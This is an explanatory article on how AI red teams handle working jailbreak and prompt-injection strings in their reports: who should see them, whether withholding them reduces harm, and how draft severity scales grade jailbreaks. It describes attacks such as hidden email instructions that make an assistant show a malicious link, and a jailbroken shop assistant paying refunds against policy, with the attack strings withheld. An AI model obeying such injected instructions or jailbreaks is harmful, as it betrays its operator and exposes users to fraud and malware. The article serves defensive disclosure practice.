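# Handling working jailbreak prompts in AI red-team reports: restricted technical annexes and executive reports

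## What a red-team report contains and who reads it

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before someone hostile does. The testers may work for the company that built the system, for a contractor, or for themselves. They write up their findings in a report, which often includes working prompts that anyone could paste into the same system to reproduce the failure.

Most public AI models have safeguards, a mixture of training and filters that makes them decline certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce a response those safeguards are meant to prevent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, reports that known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% in tests of eight openly downloadable models.

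Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker plants instructions in something the system will read while it works for another person, such as a web page or an email. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The user is usually the victim of an injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. An attack string is the exact text of a working jailbreak or injection.

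Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and describe every finding under the same headings. The system is the whole product under test, including whatever surrounds the model. The actor is the person the testers imitate, such as a criminal or an ordinary user who stumbles on the failure. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, techniques are the methods used within a stage, and the procedure is the set of steps that reproduces the result. The weakness is the flaw that let the attack work, and the impact is the harm that follows. In the email case, the technique is prompt injection, the weakness is that the model has difficulty telling its operator's instructions from the contents of an email, and the impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. Only the procedure calls for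 the attack string, and a summary can replace it. For example, Microsoft's published entry for an automated scam records that the testers passed the model a jailbreaking prompt but omits the prompt itself.

### Pattern, string, output and result

In this invented example, a shop runs a chat assistant that can look up orders and pay refunds. The shop allows refunds for thirty days after purchase. A tester posing as a customer with a three-month-old order types [ATTACK STRING WITHHELD], and the assistant pays the refund. The tester then enters the same text in forty new conversations and gets the refund in 26 of them.

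A report on this can contain an attack pattern, an attack string, a harmful output and a measured result. The attack pattern describes the kind of weakness without the text that exploits it. For the shop, the pattern might be that the assistant gives a customer's typed words the same authority as the shop's own policy. Almost every reader needs this description, since nobody can judge a repair without knowing what is broken. Including it carries some risk because it shows a skilled attacker which weakness to target, but the attacker still has to devise a working attack. MLCommons set its limit on disclosure close to this point. Maple and colleagues published the categories of attack they used, with results pooled across all eight models, but withheld the particular attacks within each category.

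Until the shop repairs its assistant, anyone with an old order and a copy of the attack string can try to get the money without having to devise the attack or understand why it works. Few people need the string other than the engineers who have to reproduce the failure and whoever tests the repair.

The harmful output is whatever the system produced, which for the shop means a confirmation message and a payment. Reading about those hurts nobody. But if a jailbreak gets a model to produce weapon-making instructions, they stay just as useful to anyone who kept a copy, even if the developer blocks the prompt the next day. Some outputs also harm the people who have to read them. The manual review for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) exposed reviewers to narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to have procedures that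 let staff step away from such material.

Here, the attack produced the forbidden result in 26 of 40 attempts, an attack success rate of 65%. A director can use that number, while a thief learns little from it except which shop to try. The larger danger is that readers will trust it too readily. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm because their automated judge still made more errors than they had aimed for, and they could not yet give a margin of error that accounted for those errors.

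Testing software tends to store all of this together. The tool described in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) records the original prompt, the altered version, the model's response and the judge's verdict for each attempt, and also produces an overall score for the run. Anyone who emails that file sends everything in it, so the writer of the report has to separate its contents first.

### Readers and their decisions

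The refund finding would pass through at least six sets of hands.

| Reader | What the reader must decide | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who maintain the assistant | What to change, and whether the change worked | Pattern, string, output and result |
| Managers who fund the repair | Whether to pay for it now, and whether to switch off refunds in the meantime | Pattern, result and an estimate of cost |
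| Directors who accept risk | Whether the shop can live with what remains after the repair | Pattern and result, in terms of money and customers |
| Auditors | Whether the finding is true and the repair real | Everything, under controlled access |
| Regulators | Whether the shop broke a rule, and whether other firms share the problem | Pattern and result, with evidence available on request |
| The model's developer | Whether the weakness lies in the model, and which other customers it affects | Pattern, string, output and result, if the model is at fault |

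Testers decide fairly little. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. An earlier edition of *WSTG*, a web testing guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, advised testers to say plainly that they do not know what a flaw would cost the business, and to leave the level of risk to the professional whose job is to calculate it. So a tester can report 26 refunds in 40 attempts, but whether that is an emergency depends on how many customers hold old orders and how much the shop can afford to lose.

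Managers mostly want to know how a flaw affects their own part of the business. Salesforce's training module *Report Penetration Test Findings* includes a sample finding for them that a weakness in the online checkout puts customer data and the integrity of payments at risk. A finance manager can use that to set priorities with the IT department and plan what to tell customers, and the finding doesn't include any input that a reader could use to attack the checkout.

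Auditors also need access to the attack string. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), calls for a manager or system owner to approve each repair before anyone makes it, and for an audit or a retest to confirm it afterwards. The retest proves the repair only if it is a "mirror copy of the original test". Without the attack string, an auditor can read the engineers' account of the repair but cannot run that retest.

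### The division of reports in security testing

Penetration testing, in which a client pays testers to break into its computer systems, had this mix of readers long before AI red-teaming. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting* divides the report in two. An executive summary goes to the people in charge of oversight and strategy and to members of the organisation whom the threats may affect, while a technical report sets out the scope, attack path, impact and suggested repairs. OWASP's *Reporting*, from a later edition of the same web testing guide, makes the division explicit. Its executive summary covers the purpose of the test, the main findings in business terms and the strategic recommendations, without technical detail. Its findings section gives the technical team everything it needs to understand, replicate and fix the flaw.

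NIST is less prescriptive about format. It notes that a report with several audiences may need several formats, and lists some of those audiences, from program managers to security engineers, but does not prescribe separate executive and technical versions. It is firmer about secrecy, because details of a system's architecture and weaknesses would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap" for exploiting it. NIST therefore recommends storing the data apart from everyday networks, encrypting it and limiting access to people whose roles require it.

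The executive summary in this tradition is short mainly because executives don't need the detail. OWASP handles secrecy separately, by encrypting the whole report and masking passwords, personal information and card numbers inside it. Even a short summary can reveal a lot. The sample executive summary in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard names default passwords on the client's public website as the worst flaw, so anyone who reads it before the client changes the passwords knows what to try. An AI red team that borrows the two-part layout therefore gives each group of readers suitable material, but gets very little protection if it sends both parts in one file.

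### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A jailbreak may be a paragraph of plain English, easy to read and rather striking, which makes it tempting to quote in a slide. Exploiting a software flaw, by contrast, often takes some skill and code that a board member would skip over. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that flaws in machine-learning systems are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws but can be easy to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the machine-generated ones that researchers have studied closely.

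The same text may also work elsewhere. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these in two out of four leading models. They also worry about universal jailbreaks that carry over from one developer's model to another's, though they do not measure how common this is. Maple and colleagues state, without testing transfer directly, that natural-language attacks work across a broad range of systems. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, classes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A report about the shop's refunds could therefore be used against any competitor that rents the same model. Warning those competitors is a job for coordinated disclosure programmes,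 which few developers yet run for jailbreaks.

Results also vary between runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe traditional security flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to grade. A single harmful response from a model doesn't establish how often the prompt would work again, why it worked, or whether people would agree that the response was harmful. Because one success is weak evidence about frequency, the invented tester ran forty conversations, and Microsoft's team sent each prompt fifty times when it probed an image generator for gender bias.

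Repeating an attack does not settle what counts as a success. In the shop example, success is easy to judge because the money either left the account or did not. When the forbidden result is text, a person or an automated judge must assess it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical outputs to eight automated judges. On the same 520 responses from one model, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%; a human annotator counted 5.0%. The cutoff also mattered. One judge scored responses to the same attack from 1 to 5, and the measured success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted but 1.3% when only a 5 did. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point, but the spread between the judges does not depend on them.

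Repairs are often partial. Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping the typed text separate from the command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so defences such as marking some text as data try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported that the agency's researchers think prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. The Record quoted the same post as calling it "a residual risk", one for organisations to manage through careful design, building and operation.

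Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about jailbreaks. They think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google disagrees and has said that fixing such issues takes long-term work across several disciplines. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a fix, since blocking a known string and its close variants takes less work than removing the weakness that made them work. As a third option, the shop could take the decision away from the model and have ordinary code check the purchase date before any money moves. The assistant might still agree to a late refund, but the code would block the payment.

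### Two ways for a report to fail

Evidence in a report can spread beyond the people who need it. Suppose the shop's tester puts the attack string in the main report for the engineers. A manager forwards the report to a colleague in finance, who copies a page into a presentation. Neither means any harm, but within a week the string is in a dozen mailboxes while it still makes the assistant pay out. The shop cannot recall those copies. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible for the same reason, and judged their material by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

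The opposite failure is a claim nobody can check. If a report tells directors only that the assistant is "highly vulnerable to manipulation", they can't tell whether the finding is serious or a fluke. Research papers can be similarly vague. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm. They recommend that anyone who reports an attack success rate also report the instructions given to the judge, the model version and the cutoff. Clean results need the same care. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that the kind of risk named in the testers' instructions affects what they elicit about as much as the choice of model does, and warns that an exercise therefore cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody told the testers to look for. Jailbreak claims can have serious consequences. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged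 jailbreak in 2026 led the US government to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Deleting the attack string from every copy of the report would prevent the first failure but cause the second. If the shop's engineers said they had fixed the problem, nobody could rerun the original forty conversations to check whether the refunds had stopped.

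## Whether withholding a working prompt reduces harm

If a public report leaves out the attack string, outsiders can no longer repeat the test. The case for leaving it out anyway depends on three claims: the string spares attackers work that takes skill or time, the flaw will stay open long enough for someone to exploit it, and the report's readers can do without the string. All three are true of the shop's refund prompt while the assistant still pays out, but not of every jailbreak.

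### How much skill a string saves

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, timed experienced red-teamers as they tried to get forbidden answers from a small language model behind four experimental defences. Each tester had up to thirty minutes per attempt. Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Leaving a working prompt out of a report would therefore delay someone with that much practice by about a quarter of an hour. The real delay is probably longer, since the averages leave out failed attempts and the time limit cut off slow ones. A commercial service with several layers of filtering may also take much longer to break.

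Li and colleagues did not time beginners, who have the most to gain from a ready-made prompt. A customer at the shop who knows nothing about language models would probably never try to get a late refund without such a prompt.

Some prompts are also harder to replace than others. Li and colleagues ran a second test on a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within thirty minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. The success rate was still lower than in the ordinary tests. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly but suspect that an attacker may need to know the field to extract highly technical material. If so, withholding a prompt reduces harm most for the most dangerous subjects, where few people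 could write a replacement.

Software offers a rough comparison. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared two collections of attacks with Symantec's records of the flaws criminals were using. The first, a public database of proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a flaw), was a poor guide to real attacks. The second listed flaws included in exploit kits, the packaged attack tools sold on the black market, and attackers did use those flaws. Kit sellers presumably choose flaws their customers want, so the packaging may not explain all of the difference. But a working jailbreak prompt is more like a kit than a demonstration, because both are ready to use.

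### How long the flaw stays open

Withholding a working prompt protects people only until the flaw is fixed, and how long that takes depends a lot on who runs the model. If a shop fixes its refund assistant on Friday, a prompt that leaks on Saturday won't get anyone a refund there. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, but no developer can change the copies people have already downloaded. A prompt that works on those copies will keep working for as long as anyone uses them, so it may never become safe to publish.

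Some repairs are shallow. A filter that recognises one string will stop people who paste it, but someone who can read the string may be able to reword it until the filter misses it. The tester should therefore try reworded versions before anyone decides that the original is harmless.

The developer also has to know about the flaw. If a tester withholds the prompt from both the public and the developer, nobody starts fixing the flaw, and the only protection left is the chance that no one else finds it.

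### What people lose when the string stays secret

Other researchers often need the working prompt, even if a director doesn't. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of research on attacks against language software, found that 36% of the papers in its sample were functionally closed-source. In conventional cybersecurity, full public disclosure typically includes the code other researchers need. Without it, honest researchers have to rebuild an attack before they can defend against it, and the survey warns that malicious people may benefit from the delay. This concern is strongest when attackers already have the method or can rebuild it faster than defenders can. The survey measured how often researchers shared their code, but not whether withholding it led to harm.

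Withholding the prompt also hides mistakes. Wan and colleagues' automated judges disagreed so much that a published success rate may be wrong. Outsiders who have the prompt and the outputs can score the attack again, but if they have only the published percentage, they have to trust the judge that the testers picked.

Defenders also need examples of working jailbreaks. Automated attacks that sent a single message had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time against the defences that Li and colleagues tested, but human testers who could hold a whole conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time. The people who built those defences had tested them against the wrong kind of attack, and could hardly have known this without seeing what human attackers did. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, so that others could build and test better defences.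 A large developer might get such examples privately, unless a non-disclosure agreement stops the tester from sharing them, but a university group or a small company that makes filters may only be able to get them if they are published.

Publishing a working prompt can also push a slow vendor to act. If the shop ignores its tester for three months, a working prompt in a newspaper would get its attention the same day, but would also cost it a lot in fraudulent refunds. The tester could first publish the attack pattern and the success rate, which would embarrass the shop without causing those losses. This works less well against a company that denies the problem, because readers can't tell who is right.

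### Strings that already circulate

Many jailbreaks are already public. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen et al., 2024) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts collected between December 2022 and December 2023. The best of them worked at least 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then leading models. Those success rates are out of date because developers have since replaced both models several times, but *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) still describes jailbreaks as freely available and widely distributed among the people who make them.

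Even when a jailbreak prompt is already online, repeating it beside its test results can make it more useful to an attacker. Someone browsing a forum doesn't know which of its prompts still work, or on which model. If a red-team report shows that a prompt worked in, say, 26 of 40 attempts on a named version last month, an attacker doesn't have to sort through hundreds of prompts that no longer work.

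The wide circulation of jailbreaks also weakens the scientific case for publishing new ones. Researchers already know that several broad techniques work. A paper that rewords one of them and raises its success rate by five percentage points adds very little to what they know about why models fail. A paper that gets past a patch with a small change mostly confirms that the patch was shallow. Researchers learn more from a previously undescribed kind of weakness, or from an attack on a defence that its makers had called robust. The counterargument is that small contributions train newcomers and add to shared knowledge, which may lead to better work later.

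Novelty makes the decision harder because it tends to raise both the benefit and the danger of publishing a prompt. A prompt that uses an old technique teaches defenders little and gives attackers little they couldn't find elsewhere, while one that uses a new technique is useful to both. Researchers can often avoid part of this problem by explaining the new attack pattern publicly and giving the prompt only to people who need to test it, though a skilled attacker may still be able to work backwards from the explanation.

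### How authors justify their choices

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an automated system for testing models over long conversations. In a trial of the system, four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts that worked, reasoning that their exact wording could help attackers without adding much to the research, but researchers who want to replicate the work can ask for the full material. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any vendor before publication, saying that the techniques were already well known and the tests had uncovered no new technical vulnerability.

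These two decisions are somewhat inconsistent. If the exact wording would help an attacker who already knows the general technique, it would presumably also help a vendor, who could block that wording and test nearby variations. A technique's novelty is a poor guide to whether a vendor would want to know that a particular prompt works on its product today, though it is a good guide to whether a paper deserves attention.

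Owiredu-Ashley also released the testing framework, including the model that writes the attacks, expecting people to use it mainly for defence. The release weakens the protection from withholding four strings, because anyone who can run the framework can try to generate new ones. Running a large model still takes more equipment and skill than pasting in a prompt, so withholding the strings does deny casual users the easiest method.

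Ackles and Whitson, by contrast, reproduced parts of a jailbreak that was already public. They considered whether their paper might make such attacks more common or more effective, but went ahead for two reasons. They thought the paper would help security researchers more than attackers, because jailbreaks already circulate widely in the communities that make them but get little study elsewhere. Their argument also depended on a close reading of the jailbreak's wording, which they could not do without printing it.

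Both reasons can serve as tests, and an author should be able to pass both. Very few red-team reports need to quote a prompt the way a literary scholar needs to quote a poem. The shop's tester can explain, without quoting the prompt, that the assistant gives a customer's words too much authority. The report would also fail the other test, because the tester's prompt is not in circulation.

Li and colleagues published only part of their collection. With help from lawyers, they removed sensitive and export-controlled material, including many of the prompts on biological, chemical and computer security, and deleted all the model responses. Readers could still study how the conversations worked without seeing the dangerous answers. MLCommons was stricter and withheld all of its individual attacks.

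### What happened when software exploits became public

People in software security have had the same dispute for at least twenty years. Supporters of full disclosure want the details of a flaw made public immediately, whether or not a patch exists, while supporters of limited disclosure would withhold some or all of them. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) argued in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that the better policy depends on how attackers respond to disclosure and patching, which researchers can measure.

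*Prioritization to Prediction*, a report that the company Kenna Security commissioned from the Cyentia Institute, found the largest difference. It covers almost 60,000 flaws added to the main public catalogue between 2017 and 2020, and draws on data from nearly 500 organisations. About a third of the flaws that attackers exploited had public exploit code, meaning a program that demonstrates or carries out the attack. Those flaws drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the other exploited flaws, across six times as many organisations.

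Some of that gap may have nothing to do with publication, since people may write exploit code for the same flaws that attackers would have wanted anyway. About four in five flaws with public exploit code also had no recorded attacks: 6.5% of all the flaws had public code, and 1.3% had both code and recorded attacks. Among flaws without public code, the share with recorded attacks was lower, at under 3%.

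The timing of publication seems to matter a great deal. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. The Cyentia Institute also found no sign that early publication makes defenders act faster. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did. The signatures that let security products detect an attack also arrived more slowly when the exploit came first.

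This is decent evidence against publishing before a patch exists, but it doesn't settle whether publication pressures vendors. The 63- and 53-day figures measure how quickly customers installed fixes. A vendor could rush out a patch because of bad publicity, and its customers could still take two months to install it. Kenna Security sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had an interest in the subject, although it had an outside institute do the analysis.

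*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure with limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. According to a Temple University seminar summary of the study, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers concentrated their activity earlier in the life of the flaw, and the flaw stopped being useful to them sooner. An organisation that patches slowly would still suffer from that change.

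Arora and colleagues found that, on average, secret flaws and published flaws without a patch both attracted fewer attacks than flaws that already had a patch. Patching a flaw that the public already knew about reduced attacks, but patching an unknown flaw caused a spike, likely because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw. If so, withholding details of a flaw doesn't keep it secret once the vendor releases a patch.

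Public exploit code is fairly rare, but it tends to appear quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws over six years. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, though a few very late ones pulled the average up to 91 days. A tester who plans to withhold a finding for three months can't assume that everyone else will too. The study recorded when code became available, so it doesn't show how many attacks followed.

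Studies of timing also depend on knowing when attacks began, and those dates are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of exploits as exploitation. This error produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Such an error could make attacks appear to begin on the day of publication even if they began months later or never happened. After they corrected it, almost two-thirds of the remaining dates were still only the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack.

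Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also describe an earlier study, by Bilge and Dumitraş, of 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret. Attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times once the flaws became public. That figure is an upper limit from a small group of flaws that were already under attack.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a newer study, gives some reason to worry less about disclosure itself. It examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, but the number that attackers exploited didn't change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure, which was 1.4% before the launch, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

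The firms in that study gained mostly by finding flaws before attackers did, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. They disclosed that flaws existed, which is closer to publishing an attack pattern than an attack string. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose which firms got access and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Still, it suggests that a company can publicly disclose many more weaknesses without a matching rise in attacks if it keeps up with repairs.

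### How much of this applies to language models

The software studies moderately support the idea that a ready-made attack leads to earlier and more widespread attacks, especially before the flaw is fixed. It is less clear whether it increases the total number of attacks. Some differences between jailbreaks and software exploits would make the effect larger and others would make it smaller, so the fifteenfold figure is not a reliable estimate for jailbreaks.

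A jailbreak is easier to use, which suggests that publication could do more harm than it does for a typical piece of exploit code.

A jailbreak prompt is also easier to replace than a software exploit. Mosk notes that finding a software flaw and producing a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher weeks. The testers in Li and colleagues' main experiment needed about 15 minutes to jailbreak a model. When a model is that easy to break, withholding one prompt does little to stop a practised attacker, though it may stop a casual one.

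Repairs to AI models also reach users differently from repairs to ordinary software. Many of the delays in Kenna Security's data came from organisations that had a patch but hadn't installed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, now allows an extra 30 days for installation before it publishes full details. A developer that hosts its own model doesn't need that allowance, because the repair reaches everyone when the developer switches it on. The developer also doesn't have to release a patch that attackers can analyse. The problem is worse for downloadable models than for ordinary software, because some users will never move to a newer version.

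Finally, outsiders can't count the attacks. The Cyentia Institute could use records from sensors on the attacked companies' networks, but the best record of a jailbreak is usually in the developer's own logs. A developer could compare how often people tried a string before and after its publication, and how many of them succeeded. If developers were willing to share them, such results would be better evidence about withholding than another study of software.

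### When withholding helps

Withholding a prompt helps most when it is new, works as soon as someone pastes it, and enables serious harm on a system in use. It helps more if few people could write a replacement, as may be true in specialist scientific subjects. The developer also has to have the prompt and be working on a fix, because otherwise the delay gives attackers time as well. For a hosted model, the tester can reconsider withholding the prompt once a retest shows that reworded versions no longer work.

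Withholding a working prompt reduces harm only a little when the technique is familiar and an experienced person could write an equally good prompt in a few hours. It still stops readers who would have copied the prompt on impulse, and readers of an executive report lose almost nothing because they had no use for it. In a research paper, withholding the prompt may do more harm than good, particularly if defenders need varied examples and the paper can leave out the model's responses.

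Withholding a working prompt doesn't reduce harm when the same prompt is already circulating with evidence that it works, or when every affected system has a lasting fix. It achieves very little if the rest of the report gives enough detail for a beginner to reconstruct the prompt. If attackers have the prompt but defenders don't, withholding it makes things worse.

Withholding the shop's string helps a lot, even though the harm is only financial, because nobody else is known to have the string, anyone can use it, and the assistant still pays out in response to it. Even after the shop repairs its assistant, the string might work at another shop that rents the same model, so the tester should keep it out of public view until the model's developer has dealt with it too.

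## Grading a finding before deciding who may see it

A tester who keeps an attack string out of public view still has to decide who inside the organisation may have it. The security team can share it among its own members, the testers can put it in a restricted annex (a separate technical document that goes only to named people), or one custodian can hold the only copy. For a few findings, the testers shouldn't write down the full text.

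Treating every finding alike causes problems. If every prompt goes to the custodian, engineers have to wait to reproduce trivial faults and will probably start sharing prompts privately. If every prompt goes into a shared folder, anyone who can open it for a harmless prompt can also copy the dangerous ones.

### A sorting procedure

A team can sort each finding in five steps.

1. Separate the attack string from the output, and sort each on its own. The shop's refund string is worth money to a thief, but the confirmation message is harmless unless it repeats the prompt. With weapon-making instructions, the output may be the more dangerous of the two.
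2. Assume that a hostile stranger has the text, and write down the worst thing they could realistically do with it. Don't lower the estimate because the text is secret now, since the team is about to decide how many people will hold it.
3. Find out whether anyone can end the danger, including on downloaded copies of the model and on competitors' assistants that run it.
4. List the people who can't do their work without the exact text. Engineers who must reproduce the failure belong on the list, and managers rarely do.
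5. Choose a destination, and record the reason, the date and the events that would reopen the decision.

| Destination | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared within the security team | Text whose worst realistic result is minor and easy to undo, strings already in wide circulation, and strings that no longer work on any affected system, even reworded | A prompt that makes the shop's assistant write rude poems |
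| Restricted annex | A string that works on a live system and could do serious harm, when someone needs it to make or test the repair | The refund string, while the assistant still pays out |
| One custodian, or not written in full | A string or output that could contribute to deaths or other harm that no repair would undo, and material that the law may forbid anyone to keep | A model's answer containing weapon-making instructions |

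When a finding seems to fit two rows, the team should choose the more restrictive one, because it can widen access later. For example, the team can move the refund string from the annex to the security team's shared files once reworded versions fail in retests and the model's developer has dealt with the weakness.

Leaving out a dangerous output usually matters less than leaving out the jailbreak prompt. Engineers test a repair by sending the prompt again and looking at the new response, so they don't need the old one. The testers can record which model answered, when, what kind of information the answer contained, and whether a qualified reviewer thought it accurate. If the developer disputes how serious the answer was, the testers may need to keep it, and the custodian should then hold it. Sexual material involving children is different, because possessing it can be a crime even for a tester.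 The team needs legal advice before such testing starts, and shouldn't assume that a custodian may lawfully store the results.

### What the CJS scale measures

The second step requires judging harm. For cyberattacks, a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) breaks this judgement into parts. Anthropic published it in July 2026, after the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon had found, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic is an affected vendor, since people will use the scale to grade failures of its products.

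Grades run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each grade to be several times more serious than the one below it. The grader scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences. If the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the few that work, the score drops, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other qualities.

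Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0. One that works on many lets an attacker repeat the attack at scale and is more likely to cover every stage of a multi-stage attack.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The grader assumes that the attacker already has the technique. This axis concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. An earlier outline of the criteria, reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), gives a high score to a jailbreak that works on the first or second try, so the attack success rate in a red-team report is useful evidence for this axis.

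Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an intermediate level for techniques that a red team could find with standard effort.

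The total gives a provisional grade, which graders can raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is alarming, such as one that reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons to raise it are that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or that the jailbreak makes another open finding materially worse.

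In the examples Mitchell reports, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets the highest grade, CJS-4, and a simple SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials gets the lowest, CJS-0.

In another of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, in the example, no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its grade is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing. A grade therefore needs a date and, ideally, a list of the tools the grader used for comparison.

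### How distribution changes the grade

Suppose a tester finds that [ATTACK STRING WITHHELD] gets a coding model to find a family of software flaws that other tools miss. C, B and W are the scores for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, and D is the full score for discoverability.

If the tester tells only the developer and both keep quiet, discoverability (D) is 0 and the total is C + B + W. If a contractor with a copy of the report posts the string on a forum, the total becomes C + B + W + D. C, B and W don't change, because the model, the string and the flaws found are the same. The leak raises the finding's grade only if adding D brings the total into the next band. Even then, a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0.

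So the number of people who receive a string can affect its grade. If a manager sees a low grade and decides the string is safe to send round the company, it may leak, and the grade would then be wrong. A team can avoid this by recording two grades, one for the present and one that assumes the string is public. The present grade helps the developer decide how fast to act. The team should use the other to decide who gets a copy, because a careless recipient could make the string public.

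Two parts of the discoverability rule need more work. An easy-to-find string that its reporter keeps confidential qualifies for both the full score and 0. Giving it the full score is safer, since the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding it. It is also unclear how many people can hold a string before it stops being confidential. Twenty annex recipients, even if all are trustworthy, are more likely to lose a copy than one reporter is.

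The rule may also reward the wrong behaviour. If a developer fixes findings in order of grade, a tester who reports privately could wait longer for a fix than one who publishes. Anthropic's graders could correct for this by raising the final grade, but only if the vendor is willing.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks but treats discovery somewhat differently. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four axes much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3. Ease of discovery is 0 when finding the technique takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 when anyone can look it up. By that description, a technique doesn't score 0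 just because its reporter keeps it private, which avoids part of the difficulty with CJS. Posting a technique that was expensive to find would still raise its score from 0 to 3 if anyone could then look it up.

The Forum also uses capability gain to set the minimum and maximum for the rest of the rating, so a weak jailbreak can't be rated critical just because it is well known. The Forum invited comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on it in the meantime.

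### How MLCommons decided what to publish

Neither of these scales covers chemical weapons or child abuse. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, covers both, and Maple and colleagues explain their decisions in enough detail for other teams to reuse their reasoning. The material they had to sort came from 264 test requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, which they had altered with twelve attacks and sent to eight downloadable models.

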